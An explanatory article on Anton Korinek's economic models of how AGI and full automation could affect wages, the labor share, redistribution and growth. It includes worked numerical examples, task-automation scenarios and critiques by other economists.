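# Anton Korinek's economic models of AGI, wages and full automation

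## How machines that replace workers affect wages

Anton Korinek is an economist who builds mathematical models of how advanced AI could affect wages, economic growth and the distribution of income. He spent his early career on financial crises and moved to AI in 2015, as Cole reported in *One Economist's Case for Taking AI Seriously* (2026). He is now on leave from the University of Virginia to lead work at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, on how AI could reshape economic activity.

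The extreme case in this research is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can perform every task humans can. No economy has had AGI, so economists cannot measure its effect on wages from past data. Korinek and his co-authors instead make assumptions about machines and markets and work out what follows. Their results depend on those assumptions and are not forecasts.

### What sets a wage

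In a bakery with a fixed number of ovens, an eleventh baker might add 60 loaves a day, a twelfth 50 and a thirteenth only 40, because the ovens get crowded. Each loaf brings in $4 after ingredients, so these bakers are worth $240, $200 and $160 a day to the owner. If bakers cost $200 a day, the owner gains from the eleventh, breaks even on the twelfth and stops there. If they cost only $160, this bakery and its rivals would want more bakers than they could find, and would bid the wage back up. Competition therefore pushes the wage to what the last worker adds, which economists call the marginal product of labor.

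Capital is everything that people produce and then use in production, including ovens, machines, buildings, robots and computing hardware. Like labor, it earns its marginal product in a competitive market. The return to capital is what one unit earns in a year, and the net return is what remains after depreciation. The labor share is the fraction of total income that goes to wages. The elasticity of substitution, written σ, measures how easily one input replaces another. When σ is below 1, the inputs are complements, and a shortage of one limits total output, as when forty bakers share a single oven.

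### Adding machine labor

Now put robots at those ovens that bake exactly as well as a human. Korinek and Stiglitz (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment*, studied this case for a whole economy. Joseph Stiglitz is a Nobel laureate at Columbia University, and the paper came out in 2019 as a chapter of *The Economics of Artificial Intelligence*. Total output Y in their model is

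Y = F(K, H + M)

where H is human labor, M is machine labor and K is the other capital that both work with. The plus sign is the strong assumption. It makes a unit of machine labor a perfect substitute for a unit of human labor, everywhere in the economy at once. (Korinek's later models split work into tasks that machines take over gradually, and there wages can rise before they collapse.) The function F has constant returns to scale, so doubling both inputs doubles output.

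With constant returns and competition, payments to the inputs use up all of output. If w is the wage and r the return to other capital, then

w(H + M) + rK = Y

Add one small unit of machine labor. Output rises by the marginal product of labor, which is w, and the new unit earns w. That accounts for the whole increase, so any changes in w and r must cancel out across the inputs already there:

(H + M) × (change in w) + K × (change in r) = 0

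Wages fall because more labor shares the same capital, and the owners of capital gain exactly what existing labor loses. This redistribution, which Korinek and Stiglitz call zero-sum, happens even though the economy as a whole has become richer.

A hypothetical economy illustrates the size of these effects. Its output is the square root of the product of K and total labor, and it starts with 100 units of capital and 100 workers. Machines then add 300 units of labor, and investors later raise other capital from 100 to 400 units.

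| | Output | Human workers earn | Machine labor earns | Other capital earns | Labor share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before machine labor | 100 | 50 | 0 | 50 | 50% |
| Machine labor arrives | 200 | 25 | 75 | 100 | 12.5% |
| Other capital catches up | 400 | 50 | 150 | 200 | 12.5% |

Output immediately doubles and the human wage halves. Capital gains 50, of which 25 comes from human workers and 25 from the owners of machine labor, because each new batch of robots also reduces the income from robots already at work. In the closely related model in *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026), the rental price of AI capital also falls together with the wage when AI capital is a perfect substitute for labor.

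How far wages fall at first depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution between labor and other capital, which is 1 in the square-root formula. In a two-input economy like this one, 1% more labor lowers the wage by capital's share of income divided by σ. If capital earns 40% of income, the wage falls by 0.4% when σ is 1 and by 0.8% when σ is one half.

### What happens once capital has caught up

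The return to other capital doubled when the robots arrived, and this higher return attracts investment. Investors add buildings and equipment until each worker has as much to work with as before, and human workers' wages return to the original 50, as the last row of the table shows. Korinek and Stiglitz conclude that workers in this simplest case are no worse off in absolute terms, provided they care about their own income and not about how it compares with other people's.

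The labor share is 12.5% both when the wage has halved and when it has fully recovered, so it is a poor guide to what workers can buy. The economist Alex Tabarrok made the general point in *AI, Redistribution, and the Size of the Pie* (2026) that a falling labor share need not mean falling labor income.

Machines that replace workers also change how the economy grows. In the slides for a 2018 talk, *Artificial Intelligence, Worker-Replacing Technological Change and Income Distribution*, Korinek and Stiglitz call the scarcity of labor the greatest constraint on output in modern economies, and the reason labor still earns about 60% of that output. Once people can manufacture labor as they manufacture trucks, that constraint disappears, and the economy can grow exponentially just by building more of everything, without further invention. They use the term "singularity point" for the moment when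 machines become cheap enough to start fully replacing human labor.

Even before accounting for land, wages take time to recover and may not recover fully. Korinek and Stiglitz cite work by Andrew Berg and colleagues in which other capital may need decades to adjust, and demand for human labor typically dips in the meantime. Wages can rise for a while if investors build other capital before the robots arrive. No employer pays a person more than the cost of owning and running an equivalent machine, and according to the 2018 slides, this cost could be less than a human needs to live. In the table, the wage recovers fully only if a unit of machine labor costs as much to build as a unit of other capital. If robots get cheaper than that, investors will put more of them in each building, and the wage will settle lower.

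### Why land changes the answer

Everything so far assumes that people can produce more of every input. But land and minerals are fixed factors, inputs whose supply nobody can increase.

Add land to the invented economy. Labor now earns half of income, and land and other capital earn a quarter each. Start again from 100 units of each input and an output of 100, of which workers get 50 and landowners 25. Now let total labor, nearly all of it robots, and other capital both grow sixteenfold. Output grows only eightfold, to 800, because the same land has to support all of it. The human workers now earn 25 and the landowners 200. Capital has fully kept pace with labor, and the wage has still halved. (Returns to robots and other capital have halved as well, so this happens only if both have become cheap enough to be worth building at those returns.)

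A factor in fixed supply, such as land, can leave workers permanently worse off because robots and people compete for it, its price rises, and its owners collect the gains. Korinek and Stiglitz add that workers can also lose out through housing, even if production needs no land and wages hold steady. Rich owners can outbid workers for good locations near the center of a city, leaving them with cheaper housing further out and a longer commute.

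As the labor share shrinks, firms gain less from inventions that save labor and more from inventions that save whatever has become scarce, in this case land. That should slow the decline. Korinek and Stiglitz doubt that it would keep an economy from reaching the singularity point, because firms near that point may still save enough in wages to make the last step profitable.

### Whether the winners could compensate the losers

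Korinek and Stiglitz trace the inequality from new technology to two sources. The first is changes in factor prices, which move income between people who had no part in the invention. Self-driving cars would lower drivers' wages, for example, while AI has already raised the pay of computer scientists. The second is the surplus that innovators earn. Any number of firms could use the same software at once, but a patent or trade secret lets its owner shut them out and charge for access. Innovators earn more than their work cost them when few people have the skills to innovate, or when the first firm into a market can keep rivals out. Even when anyone can enter and expected profits are zero, a few entrepreneurs make enormous sums and most make little.

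Because output rises, the winners gain more money than the losers lose. They could therefore pay the losers enough that nobody ends up worse off, which economists call a Pareto improvement. Korinek and Stiglitz begin with an ideal world in which this would happen by itself, because people could buy insurance against technological change before knowing whether they would be workers or innovators. The winners would then compensate the losers under the terms of the policy. Nobody can buy such insurance in practice. The contract would have to cover inventions that nobody has thought of yet and start generations before the damage, and innovators would know far more about the risk than workers. Korinek and Stiglitz argue that redistribution after the fact supplies what a complete market would have supplied, so it does not interfere with market efficiency, as is commonly claimed.

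Without that insurance, compensation depends on governments. If markets otherwise work well and transfers cost little, a government can leave everyone better off, but it doesn't have to. If transfers waste a lot of output, it may be impossible to compensate workers fully, and the authors write that workers who resist the technology are then acting rationally. If markets work badly enough, an innovation can hurt everybody, even when transfers are free.

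The case for optimism depends on taxes that don't discourage work or investment. A tax on wages discourages work and a tax on new machines discourages building them, but a tax on land rent does not reduce the amount of land. In the example with land, the government could take 25 of the landowners' 200 and give it to workers, restoring their original 50. The landowners would still have seven times what they began with. The same is true of capital that investors installed before the robots arrived. Its owners did nothing to earn the sudden extra return, so taxing it away would not affect their future decisions.

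Korinek and Stiglitz concede that the capital tax would be hard to apply in practice, because the tax office must tell old capital from new and taxing new capital would discourage investment. The argument also depends on the windfall being unexpected, since investors who expect such a tax will treat it as a cost of building anything. Land is the safer tax base, and it also receives the largest long-run gains in the model.

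In the model, a government that cannot make direct transfers can instead change the rules that determine what people earn. Shorter patents would pass an innovation's benefits to consumers sooner, but would also slow innovation. A government could also keep patents long and compensate workers with revenue from a tax on capital. The tax distorts investment, but it can still leave workers no worse off as long as the supply of capital does not shrink too much in response.

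The greater obstacle may be political. A single innovator adds little to the inequality of a whole economy and gains little by fixing it, so innovators tend to put their effort into gaining market power and avoiding taxes. During the industrial revolution, business owners had reason to support public schools because they needed skilled workers. Korinek and Stiglitz point out that sufficiently capable machines would remove that reason.

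### Two routes to unemployment

In the models above nobody is out of work for long, because the wage falls until everyone who wants a job has one. Korinek and Stiglitz give two reasons why real labor markets might not work that way.

Wages may not fall when machines replace workers. Under efficiency wage theory, employers pay more than the market-clearing wage because pay affects morale and effort. If robots make the owners rich while the firm cuts salaries, workers may find this unfair and work less hard. The firm then does better to keep pay up and hire fewer people, and the resulting unemployment can be permanent. A more severe version affects low-skilled workers whose marginal product drops below their cost of living. Without public support, they could not stay fed and healthy enough on the market wage to work productively, so employers would not hire them at that wage at all.

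Technology may also destroy jobs faster than people can find or train for new ones. Korinek and Stiglitz give one interpretation of the Great Depression as an example. Better farming pushed down crop prices and farm incomes in the 1920s. Farmers needed money to move to the cities, but the value of their farms had collapsed and nobody would lend to them. They also stopped buying what the cities made, so urban workers suffered too. On this account, moving and retraining enough people took government spending during the Second World War.

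Loans, retraining and help with moving would ease slow adjustment but would do little about pay that employers deliberately keep high. The two problems can also make each other worse. If workers judge fair pay by what they earned last year, wages will lag behind every change in technology, and unemployment may last a long time.

### A speculation about superhuman AI

The paper's final part is speculative, and the authors say that following it takes "a certain suspension of disbelief". They sketch two scenarios involving AI more intelligent than humans. In one, wealthy people buy enhancements to their own minds and become so much more capable than everyone else that they are, in effect, a separate species. In the other, AI systems develop separately from humans, who fail to keep ownership of them.

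The second path draws on Thomas Malthus, who argued in 1798 that scarce resources limit population. AI systems would need energy and materials to run and multiply, and each generation would convert these into computing power more efficiently, while human biology barely changes. At first people would gain from trade with very productive machines. Later the machines' demand would raise land and energy prices beyond what most people could afford, and the human population would shrink, perhaps simply because couples decided they could not afford enough children. Korinek and Stiglitz suggest giving people permanent, unsellable rights to land and energy, or an income that rises with the prices of both.

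This is the fixed-factor argument without human owners, and its conclusion depends mostly on their absence. As long as people own the machines and the land, some people receive the income, and the problem is again one of distribution. The constraint may also be far off, since the authors put humanity's energy use at only about 0.1% of the energy that the earth receives from the sun.

### Cowen's doubts about redistribution

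Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, was the paper's discussant at its first conference. In his chapter for the same book, *Neglected Open Questions in the Economics of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), he argued that work on automation pays too little attention to consumers. A worker who loses pay to a robot can also buy what robots make cheaply, and if prices are low enough, a modest holding of land or shares might be enough to live on.

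Cowen's argument about prices is weaker against Korinek and Stiglitz than it looks. Their model measures wages in goods, so a worker whose wage halves can buy half as much, whatever happens to dollar prices. Cheap software helps households that spend heavily on software, but it doesn't help much with rent, and Cowen expects energy and possibly land to become the scarce inputs. His remedy of giving everyone some land or a stake in a public wealth fund fits their model well, since it would make workers part-owners of the fixed factor.

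Cowen's political doubts are harder to answer. Citizens of Brunei and Qatar do little work and live largely on money from the state, and neither country is a democracy. Cowen suspects this is because whoever controls the oil can buy off any group that might oppose them. The abstract of his chapter adds that corruption might make large-scale redistribution impractical. A tax on land rent may avoid distorting the economy and still give enormous power to the people who collect it. Korinek and Stiglitz say such questions are beyond the scope of their paper, and acknowledge that they may be the more difficult ones. Their best reply would be that wide ownership, for instance through worker shareholding, leaves less money to pass through the state each year.

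Some of the workers who lose income live outside the places that collect the taxes. A land tax in California can compensate a Californian driver, but it helps a garment worker in Ethiopia only if Californians agree to send her the money. If factories no longer need cheap labor, Cowen argues, African countries may never industrialize as Japan and South Korea did, and voters who accept transfers to their neighbors seldom want to send much abroad. Korinek, Schindler and Stiglitz (2022) also warn, in *Technological Progress and Artificial Intelligence*, that AI could increase poverty around the globe and favor the countries at the technological frontier.

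## Why wages can rise and then collapse

In Korinek and Stiglitz's model, machines can replace workers in every activity as soon as they arrive, whereas real automation takes over one activity at a time. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) models this gradual process. Wages in its model first rise with automation and then fall, often well before machines can do everything.

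### Ranking tasks by the computing they need

Korinek and his co-author Donghyun Suh divide work into units much smaller than those in a job description. O*NET, a US database of occupations, lists teaching economic theory as a single task. Korinek and Suh split it into many, such as recalling a theory, preparing a slide and noticing from a student's face that she is confused. They call these units atomistic tasks and assume that the set of them never changes.

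Each task has a level of complexity, which the authors prefer to measure by the computing a machine needs to do it. This measure often doesn't match how hard people find a task. Adding two numbers takes a computer one operation, while walking on two legs over rough ground takes a great deal of computing. At any given time, machines can do every task below a certain level of complexity, called the frontier, and none above it. The frontier rises at a steady exponential rate, like the performance of computer chips, which has doubled about every two years for six decades. The automated share of tasks, Φ, is the fraction below the frontier.

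Whether Φ ever reaches 1 depends on whether the complexity of human work has an upper limit. It may have one, because the human brain has finite computing capacity. In that case, the automation frontier eventually passes the limit and all work is automated. If there is no limit, Φ approaches 1 but never reaches it. Some tasks could also remain because society chooses to reserve them for people, such as the work of priests and judges.

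People can do any task, and below the frontier one unit of capital does as much as one worker. The tasks are complements, in the way that better slides do not make up for a missing lecturer. The elasticity of substitution σ, which now measures how easily one task replaces another, is therefore below 1.

### When labor stays scarce

These assumptions lead to a formula for total output:

Y = A × [K^((σ−1)/σ) × Φ^(1/σ) + L^((σ−1)/σ) × (1−Φ)^(1/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

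L is human labor, A is the general level of technology, and K now stands for all capital, including the machines that replace workers. The formula holds as long as labor is scarce, which requires

K/L > Φ/(1−Φ)

Firms spread their capital over the automated tasks and their workers over the rest. The inequality means that each automated task has more capital than each human task has labor. A worker then earns more than a unit of capital, so firms don't assign workers to tasks that machines can do.

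If the inequality fails, there are more workers than the remaining human tasks can absorb at that higher wage. Some of them take up automated tasks alongside the machines, where one worker produces as much as one unit of capital. A worker and a unit of capital then each earn A, and output is A × (K + L), so machines are perfect substitutes for people, as in Korinek and Stiglitz's model. The point at which this happens depends only on the amounts of capital and labor, so making tasks stronger complements does not postpone it.

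### A worked example

In a hypothetical economy with A = 1, one unit of labor, four units of capital and σ = 0.5, the formula simplifies to Y = 1/[Φ²/4 + (1−Φ)²].

| Automated share of tasks (Φ) | Output | Wage | Return per unit of capital | Labor share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 100% |
| 0.5 | 3.20 | 2.56 | 0.16 | 80% |
| 0.7 | 4.71 | 1.99 | 0.68 | 42% |
| 0.8 | 5.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 20% |
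| 1 | 5.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 20% |

At first, capital sits idle because machines cannot do any tasks. Automation puts it to use, and the wage rises to a peak of about 2.62 when machines can do 55% of tasks. The wage then falls, and by the time machines can do 80% of tasks, it is back to its starting level, although output is five times as high as at the start.

Automation affects wages in two opposing ways. The productivity effect raises output, and with it the wage, when plentiful capital takes over tasks from scarce labor. The displacement effect lowers the wage as workers crowd into the fewer tasks that machines cannot do. Suppose machines can do half of all tasks and then become able to do another 1% of tasks. The productivity effect raises the wage by about 4.8% and the displacement effect lowers it by 4%, so workers gain slightly. When machines can already do 70% of tasks, the same step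 produces a 2.4% gain and a 6.7% loss, so the wage falls. By then capital is spread more thinly and labor is less scarce, so replacing labor with capital adds little output, and displaced workers have fewer tasks to move into.

More capital can reverse the fall. With nine units instead of four, the wage at Φ = 0.8 is 3.24, higher than its peak with four. As capital grows without limit, the wage approaches 25 when machines can do 80% of tasks and 10,000 when they can do 99%, because human work becomes the only limit on output. At Φ = 1, production no longer requires people, and the wage is 1 regardless of how much capital there is.

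Wages fall more steeply when tasks are stronger complements. In an economy that Korinek and Suh plot with ten units of capital and σ = 0.2, wages seem to grow exponentially until machines can do about 80% of tasks, then drop by about 85% before the automated share reaches 91%. Extrapolating from the earlier growth would not predict this drop.

### The race between automation and investment

In reality, the capital stock grows because its rising return attracts investment. New capital raises wages, while further automation may lower them, so the path of wages depends on whether capital or automation advances faster.

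Korinek and Suh show that the wage always lies between two extremes. At the lower extreme, nobody adds capital, and the wage rises and falls as in the table. At the upper extreme, investors instantly add capital until its return is back to normal, and every step of automation except the last raises the wage. Francesco Caselli and Alan Manning proved a similar result, that new technology cannot lower the average wage if investors will supply any amount of capital at an unchanged return. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) uses this result in its own model.

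Under full automation, that condition no longer holds. Every unit of capital then earns A, and the wage falls to A, no matter how much people save and invest.

If some human tasks always remain, wages need not collapse at all. Korinek and Suh take the case in which the unautomated share of tasks shrinks by a constant percentage each year, and find that wages can grow forever as long as this rate stays below the long-run growth rate of capital. They write that growth rate as

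(A − ρ − δ)/η

where ρ measures how impatient households are, δ is depreciation and η is how strongly households prefer steady consumption. With the paper's values of 0.5 for A, 0.04 for ρ, 0.1 for δ and 2 for η, the limit is 18% a year. Wages stagnate at the low level A if the unautomated share shrinks faster than that.

Below the limit, faster automation is good for workers up to a point. Wages grow by 2% a year when the unautomated share shrinks by 1%, and by 18% when it shrinks by 9%, which is the peak. Beyond 9%, capital cannot keep up and wage growth declines, reaching zero at 18%. In that upper range wages grow more slowly than output, so the labor share heads toward zero. (The paper's formal statement has it rising to one, which contradicts the growth rates that the authors derive.)

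The 18% and 9% figures depend on the paper's parameters and are not limits for a real economy. Those parameters imply that households save 56% of output in the long run and that, under full automation, a unit of capital produces half its own value every year. If households saved 30% instead, the paper's formulas would put the limit at 5% a year and the best rate for wages at 2.5%.

The paper's abstract exists in two wordings. In one, wages may rise forever if enough very complex tasks remain. In the one that Korinek and Suh posted with the National Bureau of Economic Research, wages may rise forever if automation is slow enough. These conditions are equivalent in the model because, with more tasks far beyond the frontier, each advance in computing automates a smaller fraction of the remaining tasks. The wording about slow automation is not a later correction, since the blog post *Scenarios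 for the Transition to AGI* (2024), on Marginal Revolution, quoted it in March 2024, the month that Korinek's faculty page, *Anton Korinek*, at the Darden School of Business, still gives as the paper's date.

### Four simulated futures

The simulations start from an economy in which machines can already do 61% of tasks and wages make up 66% of income. Korinek and Suh take their range for the arrival of AGI from Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, who said in May 2023 that it might be 5 to 20 years away. They don't assign probabilities to the scenarios.

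| Scenario | Assumption | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | The unautomated share shrinks by 1% a year and never reaches zero | Output grows by about 2% a year, and wages rise almost as fast |
| AGI in 20 years | Machines can do every task after 20 years | Wages rise slightly, then collapse before year 20; output growth settles at 18% a year |
| AGI in 5 years | Machines can do every task after 5 years | Wages collapse after about 3 years, and rapid growth starts earlier |
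| Burst of automation | Machines quickly learn many tasks, but a long tail of harder ones remains | Wages collapse, then recover from about year 9 |

The paper's table of parameters implies a wage of about 1.40 at the start and 0.50 after the collapse, a fall of almost two thirds. The size of this drop applies only within the model. The floor of 0.50 follows from assuming that one unit of capital does the work of one worker and that technology, apart from automation, does not change.

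Wages collapse before AGI arrives because automation takes a growing share of the remaining human tasks each year, which makes it harder for investment to keep up. In the 20-year scenario, machines become able to do about another 2% of all tasks each year. That is 5% of the remaining human tasks at the start, 10% by year 10 and 20% by year 15. In the five-year scenario, the share starts at 20%, and investment hardly delays the collapse. Without any investment, labor would stop being scarce when machines could do 82% of tasks, which takes 2.7 years at that pace. With investment, it takes about three years.

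In the burst scenario, machines learn so many tasks at once that capital is too scarce to keep labor valuable. The high return on capital then attracts investment for years, until each automated task again has more capital than each human task has labor. In the first years, wages fall much as they do in the five-year AGI scenario, so workers could not tell from their pay whether the fall was temporary.

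All four simulations leave out scarce natural resources and AI-driven research. Extensions of the model add these two factors, which push long-run wages in opposite directions.

### Who owns the machines

A collapse in wages does not make anyone poorer in this model, because the model has a single household that supplies all the labor and owns all the capital. Suppose machines in the starting economy became able to do every task overnight, before anyone could invest. The wage would fall from 1.40 to 0.50, but the household's total income would rise from 2.14 to 2.80. A real worker who owned no capital would lose 64% of her income.

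In *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*, Korinek (2024) suggests giving such workers "a small sliver" of the fast-growing output. In the overnight example, replacing the lost 0.90 would take about a third of all income at first. That share would shrink to a sliver only after years of very rapid growth.

The model also treats workers as identical and capital as interchangeable, and Korinek and Suh relax both assumptions. If people differ in the most complex task they can do, each person's pay drops when automation passes that limit, while people who can do more complex tasks may benefit. In the long run, a shrinking group could earn more and more while almost everyone else earns no more than it would cost to use a machine instead.

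If capital is specific to its task, a sudden advance in AI has no effect until someone builds the computing hardware to use it. While that hardware is scarce, it earns as much as the workers it replaces, and adding more lowers the wage. Once hardware has fully replaced people in those tasks, adding more raises the wage again. Hardware eventually earns the same return as any other capital, though the authors warn that this may take a long time.

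### Whether new jobs would protect wages

Korinek argues that wages can collapse while people keep a comparative advantage in some work, which some economists expect to protect them. Even if machines are better at everything, both sides gain when people specialize in the work where their disadvantage is smallest. But the terms of this trade can get much worse for people while it remains worthwhile. Horses still have a comparative advantage in some work, but the combustion engine destroyed most of their economic value. In Korinek's model with Suh, everyone still has a job after the collapse but earns much less.

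New kinds of work are a bigger problem for the model because its list of tasks never changes. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019) argue in *Automation and New Tasks* that technology also creates tasks in which people have the advantage, and that these tasks always raise both the demand for labor and the labor share. They attribute the slower employment growth of the preceding three decades to faster displacement, weaker creation of new tasks and slower productivity growth.

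Korinek and Suh answer that new jobs only recombine old elementary tasks. Prompt engineering, the job of writing instructions for AI systems, did not exist until recently. But it consists of deciding what you want, writing a request, reading the result, judging it and perhaps trying again, and people did all of these things long before chatbots existed.

This reply is convincing about the end of the process, because a machine that can do every elementary task can also do any job made up of them, including jobs not yet invented. It is less convincing about the years before AGI, because the model also fixes how much of each elementary task the economy uses. If new jobs rely heavily on tasks machines still cannot do, the need for human work will shrink more slowly than the frontier advances, and wages could keep rising for longer than in the simulations.

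Later models handle new tasks differently. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (2026) counts automation net of any new tasks, which avoids the dispute but leaves open how many new tasks there will be. Korinek has since made new tasks an explicit assumption. In his 2026 scenarios with colleagues, the economy gains one new human task for every two that AI automates under modest change, one for every four under substantial change, and none in the extreme scenario.

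## What decides wages in the long run

Over several decades, scarce resources and new technology greatly affect wages. In *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (2023), the Stanford economist Philip Trammell and Korinek review models that include both. They revised the survey in September 2025 and published it in the *Annual Review of Economics* in 2026.

They subtitled the 2020 version a guide to "the vast range of possibilities", but they now draw firmer conclusions. Under almost any standard assumptions, fully automating production would speed up growth dramatically and push the labor share toward zero, though automating research alone might do neither. Wages could rise or fall, depending on natural resources, returns to scale and, most of all, whether new technology makes workers more productive or only improves the machines.

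### Machines that build machines

In an ordinary economy, investment alone cannot keep growth going. Each new machine needs someone to work with it, so as machines multiply against a fixed workforce, each one adds less. Eventually all saving goes into replacing machines that wear out. If machines can do all the work, including building more machines, the next one is as useful as the last. Output is then A × K, plus a human contribution that soon becomes negligible, and

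growth rate = s × A − δ

where s is the share of output that households save and δ is depreciation. Suppose a unit of capital produces half its own value each year, a tenth of it wears out and households save 30% of output. The economy then grows by 5% a year (0.3 × 0.5 − 0.1) without a single new idea.

If new ideas also raise A, growth accelerates. At A = 1, the same households get 20% a year. Trammell and Korinek show that even if people save less as they get richer, saving cannot fall fast enough to stop the acceleration unless their preference for steady consumption strengthens without limit as their wealth grows.

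This kind of growth doesn't require a sudden breakthrough in AI. A machine able to do any job might at first be far too expensive to use, but if wages keep rising and its price does not, it will eventually be cheaper than a worker. Trammell and Korinek conclude that full automation will probably arrive at some point even if machines improve slowly.

### Rising wages with a vanishing labor share

The average wage is output per worker multiplied by the labor share. In growth rates, measured in logarithms,

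wage growth = growth of output per worker + growth of the labor share

Korinek and colleagues use this identity throughout their 2026 scenarios, because it lets them calculate each of these three quantities from the other two. The wage can rise or fall as the labor share approaches zero, depending on how much output per worker grows. If output per worker rises from 100 to 2,000 while the labor share falls from 60% to 6%, the wage doubles from 60 to 120. If the share falls to 2% instead, the wage drops to 40.

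Long-run wages depend heavily on how closely machines substitute for people. In a standard model with only capital and labor, wages grow half as fast as output if the elasticity of substitution between the two is 2. If output grows by 18% a year, wages grow by 9% and the labor share shrinks by 9%. Wages still rise because machines have become so plentiful that even a slight need for people is worth a lot. If machines are perfect substitutes, that need disappears and wages stagnate, unless something makes workers themselves more productive.

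Better robots can also draw capital away from workers. Suppose robots run one sector by themselves and people work with equipment in another. When robots improve, investors buy robots instead of equipment, and people with less equipment earn less. If a third of the human sector's income goes to equipment, wages rise only when workers' productivity grows more than half as fast as the robots'. If robots improved by 10% a year, workers' productivity would have to grow by more than 5%. Labor-augmenting technology, which makes workers more productive, has improved by about 2% a year in the developed world since the Industrial Revolution.

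### When a fixed factor runs short

Korinek and Suh extend their task model with a fixed factor, such as minerals, that earns 10% of income. They rerun their business-as-usual scenario, in which some human tasks always remain and wages would otherwise rise forever. With the fixed factor, wages peak after about 10 years, and after 25 years labor is no longer scarce.

As more machines share a fixed supply of minerals, the return to capital falls. Households stop adding capital once the return only just covers their impatience and depreciation, which together come to 14% a year with the paper's values. Automation continues, so it eventually outpaces capital accumulation no matter how many complex tasks remain. Workers end up earning the same as a unit of capital, 0.14, compared with 0.50 in the model without a fixed factor.

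This outcome holds throughout the model, but its timing varies. With one unit of the fixed factor and the parameters from the main simulations, capital can grow to more than 100,000 units per worker under the paper's formula. Labor could then stay scarce until machines could do all but about one task in 100,000. If the human share of tasks shrinks by 1% a year, reaching that point would take roughly a thousand years. A 10% share for minerals cannot, by itself, make wages peak within a decade.

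Trammell and Korinek doubt that natural resources will stop growth any time soon. They account for less than 5% of income, and that share is not appreciably rising. With a 5% share, each 1% of annual technological progress would support 20% annual output growth under full automation.

But workers may see little of that growth. If technology improves people and machines equally, wages in this model settle at a constant level, because savers keep adding machines until the return falls back to normal. If technology improves only machines, wages can still rise as long as machines are imperfect substitutes for people. With a 5% resource share, wages fall only if the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor is above 20. If machines are perfect substitutes, wages fall toward zero, because each worker competes for resources with machines that get better every year.

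### When machines do the research

Machines can also take over the tasks that make up research. In another extension, Korinek and Suh let capital and scientists produce new ideas, which raise A, the general level of technology. After a collapse the wage equals A, so it rises with A. A would have to rise 2.8-fold to reverse the collapse in their main simulations. That takes 52 years if A grows by 2% a year and less than six if it grows by 20%.

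Growth runs away once

Γ / [(1 − Φ) × (1 − θ)] > 1

Γ is the automated share of research tasks, and 1 − Φ is the share of production tasks that still need people. The term 1 − θ measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as technology advances.

To see where the condition comes from, suppose A rises by 1%. Output rises, and some of it becomes new capital, which raises output again. Capital ends up 1/(1 − Φ) percent higher. Research uses capital for a share Γ of its tasks, so research input rises by Γ/(1 − Φ) percent. But the easier ideas have already been found, which slows progress by 1 − θ percent. If the rise in research input is larger than this slowdown, each advance makes the next one come faster.

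An estimate by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues implies that 1 − θ is about 3 for the whole economy. The table applies that value to three hypothetical cases.

| Research tasks automated (Γ) | Production tasks automated (Φ) | Left side of the condition | Runaway growth? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 40% | 0.56 | No |
| 50% | 80% | 0.83 | No |
| 50% | 85% | 1.11 | Yes |

In this extension, Φ is also capital's share of income in production, so 40% is close to today's level. At that level, even fully automating research would not be enough to meet the condition. With 85% of production automated, automating half of research is more than enough. As Φ approaches 1, the condition holds for any positive Γ and any finite θ.

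Past the threshold, the model's output becomes infinite in finite time, which economists call a singularity. This is impossible in a real economy. Korinek and Suh expect fixed factors to eventually limit both production and research, but they leave a model with both forces to future work.

They also assume that A multiplies the work of people and machines alike, and the favorable result for wages depends on this assumption. If automated research mostly produces better robots, the earlier case applies again, in which better robots draw capital away from workers. Trammell and Korinek expect research to focus on machines, because improving them is usually the better investment once labor no longer limits output.

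### Explosive growth or 0.6%

Korinek co-wrote two papers in 2026 that seem to disagree about automated research. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models several research sectors that make each other more productive. For example, better chips help software researchers, and better software helps chip designers. Higher output also pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if these feedback loops together outweigh the rising difficulty of finding ideas. In a simulation calibrated to trends in AI progress, full automation of software research and 5% automation in other sectors produce a singularity within six years.

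In the September 2026 scenarios, by contrast, research hardly matters. Even in the extreme scenario, where AI raises GDP by 32%, the stock of ideas in 2030 is only 0.6% larger than it would have been without AI.

The figure is small because, in the model Korinek and colleagues use, society spends a given share of GDP on research, and AI enlarges that budget only by enlarging GDP. A budget that is 32% larger speeds up the growth of ideas by about a third, from 1.67% a year to roughly 2.2%. Most of the extra GDP arrives after 2027, so the faster growth has little time to add up. If the budget stayed larger, the stock of ideas would eventually be about 10% larger, but this would take decades.

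In Davidson and colleagues' model, AI automates the research itself. Trammell and Korinek estimate that if AI software were as capable and efficient as the human brain, the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, about as many as there are human researchers worldwide. That capacity has doubled roughly every ten months.

The September scenarios also leave out any feedback from new ideas to AI. Korinek and colleagues set the path of AI's capabilities in advance, and say that path already includes the gains from AI improving itself. So their model cannot produce a singularity, and they call its research effects "likely a lower bound".

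The difficulty of finding ideas matters as well. The September scenarios use Bloom's estimate for the whole economy, in which research effort has to grow about three times as fast as technology. Some industries have done much better. Chip performance has grown about five times as fast as the number of people working to improve it, and AI software has also improved somewhat faster than its research workforce has grown. A feedback loop that dies out in the average industry could sustain itself in these two. (Part of their progress may have come from other industries, in which case the figures make their own research look too productive.)

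None of this establishes that an explosion is coming. Some experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones, and Trammell and Korinek suggest that AI research may come to depend on data that only real economic activity can generate. Davidson and colleagues answer that bottlenecks do not overturn their result if the automation of tasks advances fast enough. That condition may not hold, and the six-year figure also assumes that software research is fully automated. The 0.6% figure is not evidence against an explosion, because it comes from a model that rules one out by assumption.

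### Keeping work for people

"Nostalgic jobs" are jobs that society reserves for people even after machines can do them. Korinek and Suh take the term from Korinek's work with Megan Juelfs. If there are enough of these jobs, labor stays scarce and wages keep growing even when full automation is technically possible. Candidates include priests, judges and lawmakers. Trammell and Korinek's survey also lists childcare, sports, the arts and human oversight of AI.

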